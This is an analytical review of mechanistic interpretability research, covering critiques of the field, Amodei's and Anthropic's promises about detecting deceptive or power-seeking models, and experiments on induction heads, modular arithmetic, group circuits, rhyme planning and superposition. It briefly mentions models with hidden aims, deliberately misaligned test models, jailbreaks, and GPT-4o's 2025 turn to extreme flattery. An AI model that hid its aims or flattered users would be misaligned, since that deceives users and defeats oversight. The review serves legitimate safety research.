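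Critics have mostly attacked the assumption that people can understand what they find. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025) makes the strongest case against it. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, so the objection comes from someone who takes the risks seriously.

Hendrycks and Hiscott start from the observation that large AI models are complex systems, with huge numbers of weak, nonlinear connections. Scientists who study other complex systems rarely begin with the smallest parts. Meteorologists, for example, do not forecast the weather by following each molecule of air. The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, whereas an explanation that a person can hold in mind takes up perhaps a kilobyte, a compression of about a billion to one. If a text that short captured the model's behaviour, they argue, engineers could probably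 have built a much smaller model in the first place. A short explanation must therefore leave out the edge cases, where no simple rule gives the right answer and where the danger often lies.

The weak point of this argument is its assumption that an explanation must fit in a kilobyte. Nobody in the field is trying to explain a whole model in a paragraph. Olah and colleagues imagined spending thousands of hours on one network, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi define faithfulness relative to a chosen set of inputs. An anatomy textbook can run to more than a thousand pages and still be useful, because a surgeon can look up the knee. A short explanation also doesn't imply that a small model could do the same job. One sentence can explain how a telephone directory works, but it can't replace the directory because it omits the numbers. Some of a language model's size may likewise come from stored facts.

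There is also some reason to expect structure in the weights. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that a model which handles new inputs well must have picked up regularities in its training data, and that regularities make a thing compressible. A network trained on randomised data can memorise it but has no regularities to generalise from. This supports the claim that the structure exists, but doesn't show that humans would recognise it or that it accounts for most of what the model does.

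The point about edge cases is much harder to answer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, supposes in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. Someone who read one label a second, day and night, would need almost 32 years to read a billion labels, without looking at how the concepts connect. People would therefore have to search the list with software and trust the software. This is good enough for explaining one answer, such as which features led the model to say "Austin", but not obviously good enough for finding out whether a model has any hidden aim at all, because that search must not miss anything important. The complexity argument therefore does little to undermine explanations of particular behaviours, but it greatly weakens the hope of guaranteeing that a model has no hidden aims.

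Hendrycks and Hiscott add that models often keep most of their behaviour after researchers remove entire layers. They infer that the organisation of the whole matters more than any one component. Backup components could also explain this result. They would make ablation experiments harder to interpret, but would not imply that there are no circuits.

In August 2025, Christopher Potts, who works on language and AI at Stanford, replied to the general argument in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025). Potts observes that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built. They should therefore be much easier to understand than living things, which biologists have not given up trying to understand. Potts grants that current methods may never provide the necessary insight, and treats the objection as a reason to look for better ones.

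The comparison with biology is right about access. A biologist cannot record every cell in an animal, whereas an interpretability researcher can read every activation exactly, repeat the run and change any number along the way. But a lack of access does not seem to be holding the field back. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call it a paradox that researchers know everything about a network at the lowest level and still don't understand it. Amodei also quotes Olah's remark that these systems are "grown more than they are built", so it is only half true that people designed them.

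Biology is also an awkward example for Potts, because biologists have explained many mechanisms without producing a complete account of any animal, and doctors discover the side effects of new drugs largely by giving them to people. If interpretability follows the same course, we should expect useful partial explanations and continued reliance on behavioural tests. Biologists also had centuries, whereas Amodei describes interpretability as being in a race with the models themselves, so the reply that we will find better methods eventually is worth less here. Potts has shown that it would be premature to call the project impossible, but it remains open whether the project will produce a sufficiently complete explanation in time.

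Williams and colleagues also respond to the charge that the field is reductionist. They answer that mechanisms exist at many levels. A neuroscientist can treat the firing of a neuron as a simple step in a larger mechanism, or ask how the neuron fires and find a smaller mechanism made of ion channels, and neither level is more mechanistic than the other. This is a fair answer, but it makes the field's boundary harder to draw. Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend a rival approach, representation engineering, which looks for meaning in patterns of activity across many neurons and uses those patterns to monitor and steer a model. If high-level patterns also count as mechanisms, it is unclear why representation engineering is a rival.

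### Where the programme ends

The name of the field does not settle this. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, found four uses of the word:

- In the narrow technical sense, it covers research that finds causal mechanisms among a network's intermediate representations.
- In the broad technical sense, it covers any research that describes a model's internals.
- In the narrow cultural sense, it covers whatever comes out of one community, which formed around Olah's work and the AI safety movement.
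- In the broad cultural sense, it covers all research on interpreting AI.

The confusion comes from the term's history. Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" when most interpretability research concerned images and consisted largely of saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that mattered most to a decision. The name distinguished the study of circuits from that work. When Olah and others turned to language models in 2021, they entered a field where researchers had been training probes and analysing neurons for years and had held their own workshop since 2018. Some of these researchers publicly complained that the newcomers were reinventing their methods. Many in the older community later adopted the newcomers' label, which by then attracted students and, as Saphra and Wiegreffe note, millions of dollars in grants from charities.

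By that stage, whether work was labelled mechanistic no longer depended on its method. Saphra and Wiegreffe mention a popular guide in which Neel Nanda, a leading researcher in the field, classified activation patching as mechanistic. He credited the technique to a paper on editing facts in language models, yet classified that paper as not mechanistic. Some researchers use the word more narrowly, only for explanations that cover a complete causal path from input to output. Their standard would exclude even the celebrated finding of induction heads, because these explain only part of the path. Induction heads are attention components that look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and help the model repeat whatever came next.

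Mechanistic interpretability has many more successes if it includes probes and steering, which are among the most practical tools that work on a model's internals. But researchers outside the programme developed probes for language models, and steering descends partly from older work on the geometry of word vectors. Hendrycks and Hiscott credit representation engineering, not mechanistic interpretability, with making models more honest and more resistant to attack. An advocate who counts those results as the programme's successes is crediting it with some of its competitors' work.

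Both defenders and critics are inconsistent about what counts as interpretability. Potts, answering the complaint that interpretability has not improved AI, counts even informal, ad hoc analysis of networks, which lets him credit interpretability with a part in every major innovation. Later in the same essay, he describes how engineers used what he calls free-form analysis to trace why OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely flattering in 2025, but he does not count this as a success for interpretability. Hendrycks and Hiscott include saliency maps in their list of the field's failures, although Olah chose the name "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish work on circuits from saliency maps.

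Mechanistic interpretability can be defined narrowly or broadly. The narrow definition covers research that identifies the internal parts and steps behind a behaviour and tests them by intervening on the network. This includes work on circuits and attribution graphs. Sparse autoencoders also count because researchers built them to find the features whose existence is a core claim of the programme, although a dictionary of features does not explain any behaviour by itself. A probe or steering vector counts only if researchers use knowledge of a mechanism to make it, or use it to test a mechanism. The broad definition covers every method that uses a model's weights or activations, including all probes and all steering. Neither definition covers methods that use only a model's text, such as reading the reasoning it writes before an answer.

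The narrow reading is the right one for judging the hard core, because a successful probe provides little evidence about circuits. It also suits a funder choosing between circuit research and better probes. The broad reading suits a company's safety team, which needs a tool that works, whatever tradition it came from. A result that counts as a success only on the broad reading is a success for white-box methods, but it doesn't show whether the search for mechanisms contributed anything.

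### What the field promised

The promised safety benefits do not follow from the programme's hard core, because none of the three claims of 2020 is about safety. Olah and colleagues presented circuits as a natural science, and the practical hopes came from elsewhere. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, many people joined the field because they believed that language models might threaten human survival and that understanding them better could reduce the danger.

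Amodei gives the most detailed public statement of what those benefits should be. His main argument is that testers who look only at a model's behaviour are relying on something a deceptive model would control. He compares this to trying to find out whether someone is a terrorist by asking them. He would like a "brain scan" with a high probability of revealing tendencies to lie or seek power, as well as vulnerabilities to jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to do what its developer has forbidden. He expects such scans to become a key part of testing the most capable models before release, and he thinks that seeing inside models might also allow developers to block all jailbreaks.

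In the essay, Amodei would "bet strongly" on interpretability becoming a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced models, an "MRI for AI", within five to ten years. He also reports that Anthropic's goal is for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Losing the bet would show that Amodei had misjudged the science. The 2027 target is a goal rather than a forecast, so missing it would show that Anthropic had aimed too high or done too little.

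Amodei is more careful about guarantees than his critics suggest. He claims only that better interpretability could greatly improve our ability to set bounds on a model's possible errors, whereas Hendrycks and Hiscott describe a common belief that a detailed understanding would let engineers make models behave as desired "under all conditions". Even setting bounds on errors would be difficult. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that a guarantee needs a much more precise explanation than monitoring or steering does, so progress on monitoring is weak evidence of progress towards guarantees.

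Anthropic introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap in February 2026, with version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages severe risks. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports that the company calls the roadmap's goals "ambitious but achievable". The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, stresses that they are public goals, not commitments, and lists 1 October 2026 as the deadline for the alignment goal. In the roadmap's 5 May 2026 version, Anthropic said that under this goal it would systematically assess Claude's behaviour, using findings from interpretability research, and would check its methods on models it had deliberately misaligned.

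On 19 October 2026 Anthropic retired the goal "in its current form", saying it wanted to reflect on which goals are most effective for alignment. It reported that interpretability had become an important part of its alignment assessments, and that interpretability evidence appears in all recent system cards, the documents it publishes with new models. It had also tested its arguments on deliberately misaligned models, though less extensively than it had intended. The remaining dated goals concern security, misuse, internal monitoring and policy. None concerns interpretability, and the roadmap does not repeat the 2027 target.

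The retired goal was also much easier to meet than the one in Amodei's essay, because it specified an activity rather than a result. A company can incorporate interpretability findings into every assessment and still miss most of the problems.

The table lists the promises. Amodei does not say how anyone should check his, so the last column proposes a test for each.

| Date | Author | Benefit | Deadline | What would count as delivery |
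|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Amodei | Interpretability reliably detects most model problems | 2027 | In blinded tests on many kinds of problem, teams with interpretability tools find more than half, raise few false alarms, and beat teams without the tools |
| April 2025 | Amodei | An "MRI for AI" that diagnoses even very advanced models | Five to ten years (2030 to 2035) | The same result on the most capable models of the day, including problems that nobody planted and that other evidence later confirms |
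| April 2025 | Amodei | Detecting deception and power-seeking | None of its own | A tool finds concealed aims that behavioural tests miss, in models its makers have not seen before |
| April 2025 | Amodei | Auditing the most capable models before release | None | A developer changes or delays a release because of an interpretability finding that later proves correct |
| April 2025 | Amodei | Blocking all jailbreaks | None | Skilled outsiders with time and money fail to find a new one |
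| April 2025 | Amodei | Bounds on errors, the nearest thing to a guarantee | None | A limit on errors, stated in advance, holds on inputs that the developer did not choose |
| May 2026 version | Anthropic | Alignment assessments that use interpretability, with methods checked on deliberately misaligned models | 1 October 2026 (goal retired on 19 October) | Published assessments contain interpretability evidence and report how well the methods did in the checks |

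Every promise here comes from one company or its chief executive. Potts, by contrast, wrote in August 2025 that interpretability had not yet come close to making AI safer, and advised the field to diversify away from safety. It is fair to judge the safety case for funding by Amodei's timetable, because no other statement in these documents is specific enough to check. It would be unfair to apply that timetable to an academic who studies grammar in language models.

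Even the goal for 2027 is imprecise. "By 2027" could mean before the year begins, which is less than four weeks away in early December 2026, or before it ends. Checking whether "most" problems have been found requires knowing the total, and nobody can count the undiscovered problems in a real model. Researchers can get round this by planting problems and keeping them secret from the testers, but planted problems may be easier to find than natural ones.

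"Reliably" has to cover false alarms as well as misses. If 10 models in every 1,000 have a hidden aim, and a scan catches nine of them but wrongly flags 5% of the other 990, it will flag about 59 models, of which only nine have a hidden aim. A developer could use such a scan to decide which models to investigate further, but could not rely on it alone to decide which ones to release.

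## Experiments that tested predictions about how networks compute

Researchers have tested the claims about features and circuits most thoroughly on small networks that do one simple task, because they can check an explanation against every possible input. Their hypotheses usually come from looking inside a trained network, so their new predictions are about what will happen when they change something in it. In one case, from November 2026, researchers made their predictions before training the network.

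### Induction heads

Language models predict words late in a text better than words near its beginning, because they have more preceding text to use. Researchers call this in-context learning. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) proposed that most of it comes from one small circuit, which the same Anthropic group had already found in two-layer models.

The circuit completes the pattern [A][B] … [A] → [B]. If a story has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" and the word "Mrs" comes up again, the circuit raises the score of "Dursley". This takes two attention heads, which are the separate units that make up an attention sublayer:

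1. A head in an earlier layer copies information about each token into the position after it. The position of "Dursley" now also records that "Mrs" came just before.
2. At the second "Mrs", a head in a later layer searches for positions that record a preceding "Mrs", and finds "Dursley". This is the induction head.
3. The induction head copies "Dursley" forward and so makes it more likely as the next word.

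The rule works for any A and B, even random tokens, so it is more than a memorised list of common word pairs. It normally needs two layers because the later head uses the earlier one's output.

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 models through training. They measured in-context learning by how much lower the loss (a measure of prediction error) was on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th. In models of very different sizes, this gap jumped from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training. A gap of 0.4 means the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th. Induction heads formed in the same window. Models with one layer never formed induction heads, and their gap didn't grow much.

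Two things that happen together may have a common cause. Perhaps models learn at this point to combine layers in general, which would produce both induction heads and other kinds of in-context learning. To test their own explanation, the researchers altered the architecture so that each head could mix information about the current token with information about the previous one:

k′ⱼ = s kⱼ + (1 − s) kⱼ₋₁

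Here kⱼ is the vector that a head uses to determine how much to attend to position j, and s is a learned number between 0 and 1. This change does what the first head would otherwise do. If induction heads are the main mechanism, one-layer models should now show the jump, and deeper models might show it sooner. Both happened. This is the best prediction in the study because it follows from the details of the mechanism and could easily have failed. The paper states the prediction before the result, but the prediction was not publicly registered, so readers cannot verify that it came first.

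The researchers also removed heads from trained models. In small attention-only models, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. The researchers did not run this experiment on their largest models, and they rated the evidence for those models as "medium" and correlational.

The later paper *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same kind of ablation in models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters predicting artificial sequences of tokens. Without induction heads, the two smaller models did no better than chance. The largest did much worse than before but stayed above chance. Removing an equal number of other heads made little difference. So induction heads clearly matter in models of this size, though one would most expect them to matter on artificial sequences full of patterns. The experiment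 is not enough to establish the bolder claim that they produce most in-context learning in large models reading ordinary text.

In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) studied theoretically when induction heads appear in a simplified transformer. They found that the training time required grows with the square of the input length, so doubling the length should take about four times as much training.

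### Addition on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, where the count returns to zero after 112. They trained it on 30% of the possible pairs of numbers. The network soon memorised these pairs, but it took around 10,000 passes through the data to get the others right. Researchers call this delayed success grokking.

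The network had learned to turn numbers into angles, and to add the angles. On a clock with 12 hours, where each hour is 30°, the sum 9 + 5 goes like this:

1. Look up the cosine and sine of each angle. For 9 (270°) they are 0 and −1. For 5 (150°) they are −0.87 and 0.5.
2. Combine them with two identities from school trigonometry. The cosine of the total is cos x cos y − sin x sin y = 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5. The sine is sin x cos y + cos x sin y = (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87. These belong to an angle of 60°, which is two o'clock.
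3. Score each possible answer c with cos(60° − 30° × c). The score is highest, at 1, when c is 2.

The neighbouring answers 1 and 3 score 0.87, so a little noise could produce a mistake. A second scale, on which each hour counts as 150°, reduces this risk. On that scale, 1 and 3 score −0.87, while 2 still scores 1. Adding the two scores gives 2 for the right answer and at most 1 for any other. The network that the researchers examined most closely used five such scales, which they called key frequencies.

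The researchers inferred this algorithm after noticing that the network's activations rose and fell in regular waves, rather than predicting it beforehand. They also took the five frequencies from the trained network, much as Hall took an exponent from Mercury's orbit. But the hypothesis then had consequences that they could check. Five cosine waves, one for each frequency, accounted for 95% of the variance in about 1.4 million output scores. Removing any of the five frequencies from the scores made the loss much worse. Removing everything except the five reduced the loss by 70%, whereas it should have increased the loss if the explanation had missed some useful part of the computation.

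*Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023), which appeared the same month, adds independent support. It analytically solves a simpler network for the same task and also arrives at waves that reinforce one another at the right answer. However, *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) describes a second algorithm, the "Pizza", that some transformers learn instead of this "Clock", and *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) notes that one network can contain more than one algorithm.

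Knowing the mechanism also let Nanda and colleagues detect progress that the test scores did not show. They measured how well a partly trained network performed when restricted to the five frequencies. This measure began to improve thousands of passes before the network's accuracy on new pairs did, so the circuit had been forming gradually. They could not predict when that accuracy would jump.

### Two explanations of the same network

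Universality, the third claim Olah and colleagues made in 2020, implies that different networks should learn similar circuits for similar tasks. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda tested this in *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), using a family of tasks that includes modular addition. Their main example was the group S₅, the 120 ways of rearranging five objects. The network receives two rearrangements, a and b, and has to output the single rearrangement, ab, that has the same effect as doing both.

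Mathematicians can represent each rearrangement by a matrix, a square table of numbers, so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining the rearrangements. Chughtai and colleagues proposed that the network looks up a matrix ρ(a) for the first input and ρ(b) for the second, multiplies them, and scores each candidate answer c by

trace of ρ(a) ρ(b) ρ(c⁻¹)

where c⁻¹ is the rearrangement that undoes c, and the trace is the sum of the numbers on the matrix's diagonal. The trace is largest when c⁻¹ undoes the combined effect of a and b exactly, that is, when c = ab. For modular addition the matrices are rotations, and the formula reduces to the clock algorithm. The new hypothesis therefore kept what the old one explained and made claims about many more tasks, which is what Lakatos wanted from a successor theory.

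It implied that a network's output scores should be sums of such traces. For S₅, the traces from two kinds of matrix accounted for 84.8% of the variance in the scores. The evidence on universality was mixed. Networks used the same family of matrix representations, but which ones they used, how many, and in what order varied with the random starting weights. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that studying one network is not enough to understand the others.

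Stander, Yu and colleagues examined the same kind of network on the same task in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (December 2023) and found a different mechanism. They saw no sign that the network multiplies matrices, apart from a trivial case with single numbers. They argue that it sorts rearrangements into classes called cosets, such as all those that put object 1 in place 5. Each neuron adds a number for a to a number for b, and the two cancel if and only if the combined rearrangement belongs to a particular class, so a neuron that fires means the answer is not in that class. Knowing which of the 25 combinations of object and place hold is enough to identify the answer.

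Most of the evidence for the matrix account also fits the coset account. Stander and colleagues proved that a network which counts the classes that ab and c share will produce scores that correlate with the traces. Both accounts also imply that removing the neurons in question will ruin performance. To distinguish them, the researchers tested a prediction that follows from the coset account but not from the matrix account. In the coset account, sums of +2 and −2 both mean "not in this class", but the network's activation function sets negative sums to zero and so loses half of this information. Replacing that function with the absolute value, which turns −2 into 2, should improve performance. Across 128 networks, accuracy reached 100% after the replacement, and the loss, already tiny, fell by a factor of about five million.

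In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) ran the same interventions on a network for which the coset account cannot be right, and the results pointed in the same direction. The interventions could have counted against the coset account, but passing them was much weaker support than it had seemed.

Wu and colleagues also found structure that both earlier teams had missed. The matrices permute a small set of vectors, five in the most common case. A neuron built from such a set is tied to one kind of matrix and is also constant on cosets, so each earlier team had described part of the same structure. This account also explains a result that had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues. Networks learn one kind of four-by-four matrix much more often than another of the same size, apparently because a full circuit for the common kind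 needs only 25 neurons, while the rare kind needs 100.

They then tested their explanation more strictly by turning it into a program that guarantees a minimum accuracy for a given network without trying every input. If the explanation is wrong or leaves out too much, the guarantee is too weak to be useful. Among 100 networks trained on S₅, the program guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45, in about a third of the time it takes to check every input. It guaranteed nothing for roughly half of the networks, many of which did not fit the explanation. The coset account gave no useful guarantee for any network. After three rounds of work on a network with one hidden layer, researchers had a verified explanation for about half of the networks tested.

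Even a complete analysis may not identify a single explanation of how a network computes. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) tested whether the field's own criteria do so, using tasks from elementary logic and networks so small that every candidate explanation could be listed. An example of such a task is deciding whether exactly one of A and B is true. One can compute this as "A or B, but not both", or as "A without B, or B without A", and the answers are always identical. In every case, the study found several explanations that met the criteria. Different circuits reproduced the network's behaviour, one circuit allowed different interpretations, and different algorithms matched the network's internal states under intervention.

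The study mentions one response, which is to require only that an explanation let researchers predict or control the network. This is reasonable when two explanations make the same predictions for every input, because choosing between them then makes no practical difference. But researchers can test a large model on only a sample of inputs, and two explanations that match on the sample may differ on other inputs. A successful intervention therefore shows that an explanation is good enough for the inputs tested, but not that it describes how the model works.

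### Predictions made before training

All the explanations so far came from networks that had already learned the task. In *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026) made their prediction before training the network. They used the symmetries of the group's multiplication table to derive a small subspace, a restricted set of directions, in which the network's representation of the inputs should settle. For S₅, this subspace has 16 of the 120 available dimensions. They hypothesized that the long delay in grokking is the time a network takes to find this subspace.

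If so, a network that starts in the subspace should have no delay. When Jeong and colleagues confined the inputs' representation to that subspace and changed nothing else, the median time to grokking fell from 64,050 training steps to 150. Starting the network closer to a random subspace of the same size did not shorten the delay.

They also predicted what would happen if they prevented a network from using the subspace. Some substitutes make certain rearrangements indistinguishable, and the multiplication table can be used to calculate the maximum number of answers the network could still get right. Across 163 such set-ups, accuracy levelled off on average within 3% of the calculated maximum. In one version, the maximum was 149 of 8,640 test pairs, and all ten networks got exactly 149 right. A theorem already guarantees that no network can exceed the maximum. The results confirm the calculation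 of what information is lost, but do little to explain why grokking takes so long.

The timing results are better evidence for that. Before seeing any data, the researchers registered five candidate formulas for how the delay depends on a network's starting point. The one they expected to win was

τ = t₀ + C α⁻ᵖ

where τ is the step at which the network groks, α is the fraction of its starting representation that lies in the subspace, and t₀, C and p are constants fitted to the data. It fitted best. They then fitted it using only networks to which they had given a head start, and asked what it implied for ordinary networks. The answer was 63,158 steps, an error of 1.4%, while the other four formulas missed by at least 29%. Since they had not used the ordinary runs for this fit, the result counts as new in Worrall's sense, whichever runs came first.

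The theory leaves some results unexplained. The exponent p was 3.2 on one set of networks and 4.4 on another, so only the formula's general form applies to both. When the researchers did not intervene, the typical network ended with about 90% of its representation in the subspace, compared with 13% expected by chance, but eight of the twenty ended with between 33% and 58% and still solved the task. For S₅, the theory ranked two subspaces equally, but networks always used the same one, and nobody knows why.

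Even so, this is the clearest case in which researchers recorded a prediction in advance, and it supplies much of what Nanda and colleagues said was missing in 2023. The series from the clock algorithm to the group circuits to the calculated subspace is progressive by Lakatos's definition, because each step explained more than the last and some of the new predictions came true. But the series covers a very narrow range of tasks. Jeong and colleagues point out that their subspace is undefined for a task without algebraic structure, and most of what a chatbot does has no known algebraic structure.

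### Chinchilla's multiple-choice circuit

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind tried the same approach on Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. They studied how the model answers multiple-choice questions, but only how it gets from the text of the right answer to the letter A, B, C or D, not how it knows which answer is right. A 7-billion-parameter version could not do this and scored 26%, where guessing gives 25%. The full model scored 68%.

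The researchers had success in finding the relevant components. Chinchilla has 80 layers, each with 64 attention heads and an MLP, for a total of 5,200 components. The researchers took the activations of 45 of these from a run on one question and patched them into a run on another. The model then gave the letter of the first question's answer almost as reliably as if it had been answering that question. These 45 components are only the last stage of the circuit. Some of them, which the researchers called correct-letter heads, attend from the end of the prompt to the letter of the right answer and copy it.

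The team found it harder to say what those heads compute. They guessed that the heads use a general feature for "Nth item in a list", so that a head picks out, say, the third label whatever that label is. If so, the explanation should still hold when the labels change, and the team rewrote the prompts to test this. Changing the punctuation or dropping the introduction made no real difference. With random letters such as O, E, B and P in place of A to D, the simplified account recovered only a third to a half of the effect. With the numbers 1 to 4, the heads seemed to contribute nothing, though the model also did badly on those prompts.

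The prediction came before the result, and it partly failed. Lieberum and colleagues reported this plainly and concluded that the heads use a mixture of a general list feature and something specific to the usual letters. That revision accounts for the failure but does not yet predict anything new. The study shows that the tools for locating a circuit work at 70 billion parameters, but that locating a circuit is far from enough to predict what it will do on unfamiliar input.

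### Circuit tracing in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The attribution graphs that Anthropic published in March 2025 gave a more detailed picture of a commercial model. Lindsey and colleagues call their examples existence proofs and "undoubtedly a biased sample". They chose them from the prompts on which tracing gave satisfying insight, about a quarter of the total by their own impression, with no scoring rule that another team could apply. But they fixed the labels and groupings of features before measuring the effects of interventions, which prevents the most obvious way of fitting the explanation to the results. Some of the reported effects on other features were guaranteed, because the method holds part of the network at values that agree with the graph. The researchers therefore put most weight on changes in what the model writes.

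Haiku uses two paths at once to add 36 and 59. One estimates that the total is near 92, while the other works out the last digit, using a feature that responds to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. The researchers noticed that this feature was also active in text with no visible sums, including a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal began around 1960, so one can get the year of volume 36 by adding 36 to 1959, and the model predicted 1995. If the feature really does this addition, then replacing it with the "9 plus 9" feature should give a year ending in 8. When the researchers made this swap, the model changed its prediction to 1998. A description of the feature that only summarised arithmetic prompts would not have predicted this change in a citation.

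In the best-known example, Lindsey and colleagues expected Haiku to improvise its rhymes, choosing a word only at the end of the line. But features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break of the "grab it" couplet suggested that it planned ahead. They tested this by adding features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems. In 70% of cases, the model wrote a line that ended with the added word. Suppressing "rabbit" also changed words in the middle of the line, so the plan affected more than the ending.

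The researchers had guessed that the model did not plan ahead, so its planning was a discovery. The predictions they confirmed were about what would happen when they changed the plan. The method showed that their own guess was wrong, which counts in its favour. However, they found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, and they could not tell whether the model had improvised the others or their feature dictionary had missed the plan.

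### Do other models plan their rhymes?

Researchers outside Anthropic have looked for the same mechanism in models with public weights. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) tested Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, on the same "grab it" line. The model completed the couplet with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." No circuit met the study's two criteria for planning. The evidence suggested that the model improvised, combining cues from sound and topic late to select the rhyme, as Anthropic's team had expected Haiku to do.

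Model size might explain the difference. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) reports circuits for up to 100 couplets per model, and an interpretable rhyming circuit appeared in the larger models, such as Qwen-3 14B. Halfway through the second line, features for "near the end of a line of poetry" become active and help produce the rhyme. A circuit like this shows how a model produces a rhyming word, but the model may not have chosen that word at the line break.

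*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, May 2026) addressed that question with models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families at more than ten sizes. Probes trained on the activations at the line break could detect information about the coming rhyme in all three families, and did so better in larger models. Patching those activations showed that only Gemma-3-27B used the information. In that model, at around layer 30, the rhyme stops depending on the rhyme word in the first line and starts depending on the line break, and five attention heads account for about 90% of the effect. In every other model, patching the line break had almost no effect, and the rhyme continued to depend on the earlier word.

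A researcher who used only the probes would have concluded that all of these models plan. The patching results suggest that Haiku's mechanism is real, since at least one unrelated model has something similar, but also that most of the models tested write rhymes without it. So far, universality has held for the broad families of solutions that small networks learn, but not for the particular circuit that a given model uses, so researchers still have to examine a new model's internals to learn how it does something.

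## How the theory was revised: from neurons to sparse autoencoders and back

Before researchers can explain a network, they have to decide which parts of it to study. Until about 2021 most of them studied single neurons. From 2022 they turned to the directions that sparse autoencoders find, and in the autumn of 2026 several teams argued that neurons had been a good choice. Researchers who change their minds twice in six years may be learning from their mistakes or returning to old ideas without making progress. Lakatos's third question, whether each revision added something testable or only excused a failure, helps to tell which.

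### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Some neurons respond to more than one feature, which made the claims of 2020 harder to use. An early example was the InceptionV1 neuron that responds to both cats and cars, and the problem looked worse in language models. *Towards Monosemanticity*, a 2023 paper from Anthropic, describes a neuron in a small language model that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A rater scored a sample of that model's neurons from 0 to 14 according to how well any hypothesis explained them, and the median score was 0.

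Olah and colleagues attribute this to superposition, but polysemantic neurons are not by themselves evidence for it. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists three other possible causes. The simplest is that the features don't line up with the neurons. Suppose a network has two neurons and represents Texas by the direction (0.6, 0.8) and California by (0.8, −0.6). The first neuron responds to both states, even though there are as many neurons as features and the two directions are at right angles. A network might also represent features nonlinearly, or use a compositional code that doesn't divide into features at all.

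In 2020 the superposition hypothesis did little more than accommodate the anomaly. Olah and colleagues supported it with a single circuit, in which a car feature seemed to be spread across dog neurons, and they did not work out when to expect superposition in a network.

### The toy models of 2022

Elhage and colleagues worked this out two years later in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They invented their own features, so they knew what a correct analysis should find. Each input x was a list of n numbers, one per feature. Each number was zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise a random value between 0 and 1. A small network had to squeeze the list into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then rebuild it:

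h = W x

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀ h + b)

Here h is the compressed version, each column of W is the direction the network assigns to one feature, b is a list of learned offsets, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Training reduced the squared difference between x and x′, weighting errors on some features more heavily than on others.

The network had five features to represent with only two numbers, and how many it kept depended on S. When every feature was always present (S = 0), it kept the two most important, at right angles. At S = 0.8 it kept four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At S = 0.9 it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

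To see why, suppose feature A has the direction +1 and feature B the direction −1, so that both share one number, h. If A is 0.8 and B is absent, then h is 0.8. Reading it back gives 0.8 for A and −0.8 for B, and ReLU turns the −0.8 into 0, so both values are recovered exactly. If B is also present, at 0.5, then h is 0.3, and the network recovers 0.3 for A and 0 for B. At S = 0 this collision happens on every input. At S = 0.8 each feature is present 20% of the time and both are present only 4% of the time, so the network can represent a second feature with the same number and rarely make this error.

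This improved on the 2020 hypothesis by linking superposition to sparsity, which experimenters could vary. The network could have kept two features at every level of sparsity, as it does without the ReLU. The result also suggested that language models should use superposition heavily, because most features of language are sparse (few sentences concern the Golden Gate Bridge, for example), and that a method that looks for sparse combinations of directions should recover the features. However, the toy network only had to store its features, while a real one also has to compute with them, so the experiment showed that superposition could happen but not that it explained any particular neuron.

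Another option was to build networks with less superposition. *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*, a summary of work from earlier in 2022, reports that a different activation function raised the share of neurons for which a person could quickly find a clear hypothesis from 35% to 60%. The new function may have achieved this partly by making other features harder to see. Most researchers worked on dictionaries instead.

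### What the dictionaries recovered

Anthropic's 2023 paper tested the prediction on a model with one layer and 512 neurons, using a sparse autoencoder with about 4,000 features. The median feature scored 12 on the scale where the median neuron had scored 0. Some features responded to Arabic script and others to DNA sequences. Cunningham and colleagues got a similar result the same year with automated scores.

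The most impressive confirmation came in 2024, when Templeton and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet. They trained the dictionary only on text and used no images to label the Golden Gate Bridge feature, but the feature also responded to photographs of the bridge. This response is a new fact by Worrall's standard. They also tested the feature by steering, and when they turned it up far enough, the model described itself as the bridge.

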